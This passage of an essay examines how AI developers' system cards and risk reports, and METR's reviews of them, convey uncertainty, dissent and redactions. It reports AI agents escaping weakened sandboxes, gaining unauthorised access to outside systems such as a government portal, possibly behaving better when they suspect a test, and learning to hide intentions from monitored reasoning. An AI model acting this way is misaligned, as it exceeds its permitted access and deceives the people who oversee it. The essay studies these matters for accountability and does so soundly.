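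In the same September post, OpenAI also reassured readers that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release. That sentence includes no source of uncertainty, though the post supports it with test results. In a set of attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. OpenAI also set traps modelled on an incident in July, when its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. GPT-5.6 Sol pursued the forbidden targets in 56 per cent of the trials that simulated the original test, and Astra never did.

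"Never" needs a number next to it. If a model misbehaves in none of *n* independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its true rate of misbehaviour is about

3 / n

After 100 clean trials, the true rate could still be 3 per cent. The text of the post doesn't state how many trials were run. OpenAI could have added that number and the resulting upper limit with little loss of trust, judging by the experiments in which numerical ranges barely affected trust in the people who gave them.

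A larger sample would not help if the model recognised the traps. According to the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's system card for a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reports more signs that the model recognises when it is being tested. The same commentary says the original Astra was already good at recognising tests, sometimes without mentioning it. If so, its clean record could partly reflect caution when it knew it was being tested.

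### Anthropic's "low" risk

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. In the executive summary of the model's *System Card* (2026), the company writes that "the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low". *Misalignment* means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The summary gives no reason to doubt this reassuring message and refers readers to a separate document from August for the argument.

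The report that the card refers to, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), lists its main limitations on pages 67 and 68. Models might be better at acting in secret than the company believes, their abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as they grow, they might recognise tests more often than it believes, and some forms of misalignment might appear only in particular situations and be harder to find than expected. All four are gaps in the evidence, so Anthropic has named missing data as the source of its uncertainty, but few readers of the card will reach those pages.

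Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had disclosed more. In the executive summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, it rated the same risk as "low rather than very low" and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Someone who reads only the Opus 5.5 summary learns that the rating "remains" low, but not that it had recently been very low or why it was raised.

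The September summaries treat biological weapons the other way round. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 could help someone with basic training make a known weapon but could not replace the rare experts needed to invent a new one. The summary doesn't explain where the uncertainty came from. For Opus 5.5, the company reached the same conclusion without that phrase, but explained that the new model had not overcome several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the higher level. I find the second version more useful, even though it doesn't mention uncertainty, because another expert could test whether the weaknesses are still there.

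In other sentences of the Opus 5.5 summary, Anthropic reports looking for a problem and not finding one. It has "not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak", meaning a trick that defeats the model's safeguards in a very dangerous way. Readers can't judge how reassuring this is, because the sentence doesn't include how hard the testers looked. The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), is similarly brief about the alignment testing, which it describes as broader than before, "though it still has limits".

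A later release shows why those limits matter. In November, Anthropic again rated the risk from unsafe behaviour as low for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test with more than 1,800 scenarios in a *sandbox*, a closed environment meant to keep a model from reaching anything outside it. Anthropic had deliberately weakened the sandbox, and the model could complete most of the tasks only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 21 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 39 per cent for Mythos 5.

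With so many scenarios, sampling error is small. If the scenarios are independent, the 95% interval around 3.1 per cent runs from about 2.3 to 3.9. But the new models' outputs mentioned suspicion of a test more often than those of any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. The improvement could be genuine, or the models could have learned to behave better when they suspect a test, and the interval does not reflect that uncertainty.

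METR had anticipated this difficulty in its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. It found the model's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour, and it warned that it might become *more* worried if later models misbehaved much less. This reasoning is consistent, although it sounds as if no result could ever count in a model's favour. If visible misbehaviour is evidence that the monitoring works, its disappearance must be some evidence that the monitoring has stopped working. Testers need another source of information to tell whether the monitoring has failed or the model has improved, and METR thinks they can get it only with deep access to a company's internal systems.

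A yes-or-no threshold can also hide uncertainty. One of Anthropic's tests for AI research is whether AI has doubled the pace of the company's own development for a sustained period, and it reported that its measures did not show this for Opus 5.5. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi writes that by November METR had estimated an acceleration of about 1.9 times, and potentially up to 3, from a different model that Anthropic used internally. An estimate like that could fall on either side of the threshold, so a card that reported only "below" or "above" would hide how close the call was.

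### One sentence rewritten

The Opus 5.5 summary supports its conclusion about AI research with a sentence that sounds like independent confirmation: "External testing produced findings consistent with this determination." That testing included an evaluation by METR, which METR's own summary (2026) describes as preliminary. METR had access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks. It asked whether the model would *dramatically* accelerate research at Anthropic, and its work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance" with any particular threshold in the company's policies.

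Anthropic could have written:

> METR tested the model on five tasks over ten business days, and its findings are consistent with this determination. METR did not test whether the model crosses our threshold, and a longer evaluation could lead to a different conclusion.

The new version makes the same claim and gives missing data as the reason for doubt. Every fact in it was available when the card came out. But only Anthropic could rewrite "with some uncertainty" in the earlier card, because only Anthropic knows what it was uncertain about.

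Ratcliff and Wicke's study of genetics news provides the best experimental support for the change. Readers found an article more credible when the scientists behind a discovery voiced the doubts about it than when outsiders did. METR has already published the limits of its own testing, so readers will learn about them from Anthropic or from someone else. The experiment suggests that Anthropic does better if it tells readers first.

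The rewritten sentence would probably make some readers trust the conclusion less, as the admission of missing data did in the experiments by Schneider and colleagues. That would be reasonable, since five tasks over ten days are limited evidence about a company's whole research programme. It is harder to predict whether the sentence would also lower trust in Anthropic, because the scientists in Ratcliff and Wicke's study were strangers to their readers and were not selling a model.

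## Disagreement and withheld results in AI developers' reports

METR also reviews the risk reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are safe enough to use. These reviews are the closest real counterpart to the invented report with divided specialists, because an outside expert examines the company's argument and publishes its objections. In each of three reviews published between October 2025 and May 2026, METR accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion but rejected parts of the reasoning.

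### The right conclusion from weak evidence

One danger covered in Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 was that an AI able to do research without people could make AI or weapons technology advance faster than anyone could manage. Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe of this kind from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, was very low.

The company argued that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily replace even its entry-level researchers. Its models had already reached the top scores on most of its tests of this ability, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the software around it.

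In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR found several faults with this survey:

- The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 1 per cent had to give the same answer as one who put it at 49 per cent.
- The question appeared under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see", which may have nudged people towards reassuring answers.
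- Five of the 16 employees at first gave a more worrying answer, and Anthropic went back to those five to clarify what they meant.

A follow-up of this kind can move the result in only one direction. Suppose one employee in five would change sides if asked to think again, whichever answer they gave first. If Anthropic went back to all 16, the expected number of worried employees would be

5 − (5 × 0.2) + (11 × 0.2) = 6.2

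If Anthropic followed up only with the five who were worried, the number would be 5 − 1 = 4. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressured anyone, but METR had seen only summaries of the conversations.

Besides the problem with the survey, METR pointed out that AI could speed up research dramatically without automating all of it, for example by running every experiment while people chose the direction. METR also wanted an argument for Anthropic's assumption that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields.

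METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6, and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a risky field of science.

### Data or judgement?

Anthropic and METR disagreed about the data on only one point. Anthropic had written that "none of the participants" believed the model met the threshold, but it told METR in correspondence that one of the five employees had not directly answered the question. The accurate result was therefore that 15 employees put the chance below 50 per cent after the follow-up and one gave no usable answer.

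METR expected Anthropic to correct this, so it wrote two reviews, one of the original text and one that assumed the correction. METR (2026) published both on 8 May and recommended the original to readers. In the rest of the dispute, both sides had the same survey results but disagreed about how much the results could prove.

METR's review of a second Anthropic report, on *sabotage*, followed the same pattern. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that help cause a later catastrophe. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". But it marked its agreement as "Uncertain" on one of Anthropic's four main claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from the company's tests. METR expected the model to recognise many of the artificial scenarios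 in those tests and knew of misbehaviour that the tests had missed. It also wrote that it would have been less confident in the overall conclusion if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

None of the experiments on trust tested a critic who, like METR, accepts the conclusion but rejects the argument. The closest is by van Antwerpen and colleagues, who found that readers of news articles lost more trust in a scientist when the dissenter worked in the relevant field. METR works in the relevant field, so on that evidence its criticism should reduce trust in Anthropic somewhat. But the dissenters in those articles called the finding itself debatable and gave readers no other evidence for it.

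METR did, and that could make a reader believe the claim more while thinking less of the company's case for it. Suppose she starts with even odds that the risk is very low, and at first takes the staff survey as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5. Her odds become 5 to 1, or 83 per cent. Then she reads the review, cuts the survey's ratio to 1.2, and gives METR's own evidence a ratio of 8:

1 × 1.2 × 8 = 9.6

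Her odds are now 9.6 to 1, a probability of about 91 per cent. These ratios are invented, but her belief rises whenever METR's evidence adds more support than the survey lost.

Readers of METR's reviews also have more to go on than participants in the news experiments, who learned only who the dissenter was and that he or she disagreed. They can check each objection against the passage it concerns. For example, they can see without relying on METR's reputation that a survey whose lowest answer is "less than 50 per cent" can't show that a chance is very low.

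### What METR saw, and who could stop it publishing

Anthropic gave METR much more information than it gave the public. For the first review, of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the material METR received included the complete report, an internal critique of it and sample data from Anthropic's tests of the models' behaviour. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions in writing.

One of those assumptions concerned the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. If a company penalises bad intentions in this text during training, the model may learn to stop writing them down, which makes the text less useful for monitoring. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records that Anthropic first described this training pressure as negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found evidence, apparently new to the company,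 that the pressure may not have been negligible. It then revised parts of its report.

Reviewers with private access can also learn of weaknesses that a company has left out of its report. Anthropic had published a score for how well Opus 4.6 could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. It told METR privately that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. METR became slightly less worried about the model's stealth and slightly more worried that other experiments contained unnoticed errors. METR mentioned the problems in its review but did not assess whether Anthropic should have disclosed them in its own report.

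METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic read every review before publication. The table shows how this affected the three reviews.

| Subject of the review | Published | Anthropic's power over the review | Changes before publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | October 2025 | Could check for confidential information | None |
| Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | Could redact, or veto the whole review | METR reworded one minor point |
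| Automated research, Opus 4.6 | May 2026 | Could redact, or veto the whole review | None |

A veto matters even if the company never uses it, because readers can't tell how harsh a review would have to be for the company to block it. METR wants to limit Anthropic's control to redactions in future. However, Anthropic let METR say publicly, throughout both 2026 reviews, that the work was under way, so outsiders would have known if a review was missing. Anthropic would then have resembled the doctor in Sah and Read's experiments who "refused to provide" a rating.

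The published reviews also show less disagreement than there was at the start. An earlier version of the 2025 review listed 23 issues, six of them significant. The final version listed 12, three of them significant, mostly because Anthropic had changed its report in response. Reviews are supposed to lead to such corrections, but as a result, a company that argues with its reviewer early and fixes its mistakes will appear to have made fewer, and readers who judge by the number of objections will view it more favorably.

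Experiments on who voices a doubt, such as Ratcliff and Wicke's, don't cover this arrangement either. METR made the criticisms, but Anthropic asked for them and supplied the documents they were based on. Some readers will give Anthropic credit for that, while others may suspect that a reviewer who depends on a company for access will avoid offending it.

### Redactions that a reviewer has read

METR read the complete text of both sabotage reports and publicly assessed what Anthropic had removed. Anthropic (2025) said it cut text from the earlier report that would either have directly helped people misuse its models or have revealed commercially sensitive information without enough benefit to the public.

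METR assessed what kind of material Anthropic had redacted, whether Anthropic's stated reasons were accurate, whether the redactions fairly balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether any redacted text mattered to METR's own disagreements with the report.

The 2025 cuts covered how Anthropic filters data and trains its models, how the models differ between generations, and the state of its internal research. Anthropic marked each cut where it occurred, and METR confirmed this, so readers knew that Anthropic had not removed anything else without saying so. METR found the cuts justified on balance, but two affected its assessment. One removed an estimate of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model. Even METR could not verify this estimate. The other cut removed details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus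 4. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a note that it had shared this information with the reviewers.

The Opus 4.6 report had five redactions. Anthropic labelled four of them "intellectual property protection" and one "public safety reasons". METR agreed with most of these labels but found that one of the four passages contained no intellectual property, only commercially sensitive information. It thought the safety label should also have mentioned the company's operational security. METR also thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside, but that publishing any of the five would not have greatly improved the public's understanding of the risk.

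The experiments by Nyhan and colleagues on redacted government documents come closest to this case. The blacked-out passages had only a small effect on belief in a conspiracy, so five short redactions in a long report would probably do little harm. But nobody in those experiments had read the hidden text and vouched for the redactions, so the results can't show how much a reviewer like METR helps.

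In theory, it depends on how likely the reviewer would be to object. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a redaction hides something that would change the report's conclusion. She expects METR to approve 95 per cent of harmless redactions and 30 per cent of harmful ones, because it might miss something or feel unable to object. After METR approves, the chance that the redaction is harmful is

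(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 7 per cent

If she thinks METR would approve 70 per cent of harmful redactions, the answer is 16 per cent, and the approval hardly reassures her. The first assumption is more plausible when the reviewer sometimes complains in public, as METR did about the labels.

A reviewer can vouch only for what the company asks it to examine. The contents list of Anthropic's February report includes an entry labeled only "[Appendix redacted]". METR reviewed a different part of the report, and Anthropic did not ask it to comment on any redactions in that part. Anthropic promised more in its April 2026 update on Claude Mythos Preview, writing that some external reviewers would see the redacted text and that it would ask all of them whether the redactions were appropriate.

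METR has given similar assurances about other developers. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says at the start that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. After OpenAI reviewed another METR report before publication, METR employee Lucas Sato listed the cuts, which included longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and wrote that they had not affected METR's conclusions or tone. Readers can learn from such a list what kind of information is missing without seeing the information itself.

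Developers have good reasons for some of these cuts. Details of training methods would help competitors, and a company that publishes them alone puts itself at a disadvantage. Details of monitoring could help an attacker, or even the model being monitored. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic acknowledges that some of its internal monitoring can be disabled in simple ways, as thezvi (2026) describes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. When Anthropic asked several of its models to guess the monitoring's most important weaknesses, their answers did not include these methods. Publishing the methods would reveal them to any later model that came across the report.

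### The incident missing from the August report

No outside organisation vouched for the redactions in that August report. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can demand an external review, had not asked for one. Anthropic had its own model, Mythos 5, review a draft, gave it access to internal messages, documents and code, and published the result.

*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the AI-written review called the section it assessed candid and largely faithful, but described part of it as "more reassuring than the full record supports". The review also objected that Anthropic had completely removed an incident that was among the most informative about whether its models behave as intended. It argued that the company could have published a less detailed account of the incident, and that "the public record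 is poorer for its absence". Anthropic called the criticisms fair but still left the incident out.

This is a harder case than the five cuts in the Opus 4.6 report, because readers have been told that the hidden text is important. The closest evidence comes from experiments by John and colleagues on people who refused to answer embarrassing questions. On that evidence, the redaction should damage Anthropic's reputation for honesty more than a short, unpleasant account of the incident would have done. However, those people offered nothing else, while Anthropic published a long list of its failures and the complaint about the redaction. It may also have had a security reason that it couldn't explain without revealing the incident.

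The blogger thezvi, an expert reader, seems to have come away from the report trusting Anthropic more but believing its claim of low risk less, which fits neither simple prediction. He calls the report a "moderately positive update", provided that Anthropic isn't "silently omitting the worst of it". Anthropic disclosed mistakes that it did not have to disclose, and thezvi had expected mistakes at least as bad but had not expected the company to reveal them. He also found its safety arguments weaker than he expected, and he leans towards calling the risk medium.

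Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports the increase in the rating from "very low" to "low". Anthropic wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low", and its senior staff had argued for and against the increase. Anthropic disclosed their disagreement, though in a review written by its own model and appended to the report. Divided experts lost credibility in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, but Anthropic also chose the more cautious rating, which makes its report more like the tap-water warnings, where trust held up.

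### What the law lets developers withhold

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. As far as those concerns allow, they must describe what kind of information they removed and why. They must also keep the unredacted text for five years, but the law doesn't require an outside reviewer to see it.

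METR's complaint about labels would matter under these rules because commercial sensitivity is not on the list. A developer that removed a passage from one of these documents for that reason would probably have to argue that the passage was a trade secret. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. A developer that sincerely misjudged how much a staff survey can prove would probably be exempt.

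The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed developers to publish a redacted safety protocol, but the attorney general and the state's homeland security division could ask for a copy with only the redactions that federal law required. Lawmakers later rewrote the Act to follow California's law more closely, and it takes effect in January 2027.

In the European Union, companies can sign a code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories whose models pose systemic risks give their model reports to the EU's AI Office without redactions, unless national security law requires redactions. The public may get only a summary, from which companies can remove whatever would weaken their safety measures or expose sensitive commercial information. The code doesn't require companies to give the public a reason for each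 removal.

In Europe, a regulator can therefore check redactions that readers can't, while in California, readers should at least learn why text was redacted. The experiments provide little evidence on which arrangement protects trust better. Giving a reason did not clearly help in the government-document experiments, and none of the experiments tested whether readers are reassured when a regulator has the full text.

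### Failures disclosed late

A report can also omit a problem because the company hasn't discovered it yet. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping to make biological weapons did not work on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later searched the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse.

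The February Risk Report appeared in the middle of this period and did not consider those platforms as a source of risk. In August, Anthropic retrospectively raised its February rating from "very low" to "low" and warned that other problems of this kind were now more likely. METR's review of the February report did not cover the sections on chemical and biological weapons, so it could not have caught the mistake, and METR's approval did not apply to the whole report.

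A caveat in February about unexamined systems might have limited the damage, as admitting uncertainty did for the health authority in *When evidence changes*. But the health authority had only received new evidence, whereas Anthropic had failed to check its own filters, which readers may find harder to forgive.

Outsiders struggle to judge how complete a late disclosure is. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. The incidents had gone unnoticed for about three months. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company attributed the access to a mistake in setting up a third party's test environment. The office of US Representative Casar (2026) then published a letter listing questions that Anthropic had not fully answered. The office asked which models and what period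 the company's review of 141,006 test runs had covered, whether anyone had warned the company beforehand, and whether it could now confirm that there were only three incidents.

A case involving OpenAI raises a different question, about the delay between discovery and disclosure. In June 2026, one of the company's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it to the government on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days later, depending on the day it found out. A hearing followed in October.

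Nobody outside OpenAI heard anything from June to September. The company had nothing to report until August, but after that it was withholding information, at least while it prepared a report. Sah and Read's participants would probably not have noticed the silence in either period, since people rarely penalised a gap that nobody had pointed out. Once the dates became public, OpenAI was more like the people in John and colleagues' experiments who lost others' trust by choosing to hide something.

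That comparison may be too harsh on OpenAI. A company that finds signs of unauthorised access has to establish what happened, and early publicity could help others exploit the same weakness before the system's owner fixes it. These are better reasons for withholding the details from the public than from the affected government, which can help investigate and protect its own system. The dates don't show how OpenAI spent the time.

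Legal deadlines for reporting AI incidents vary. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's deadline is 72 hours. Signatories of the EU code have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. California's definition mainly covers incidents that cause death or injury, and cases in which a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent entering a government portal without hurting anyone might not qualify. Reports of incidents that do qualify go to a state office and are exempt from California's public records law, so a company can meet its deadline without telling readers of its next system card anything about what happened.
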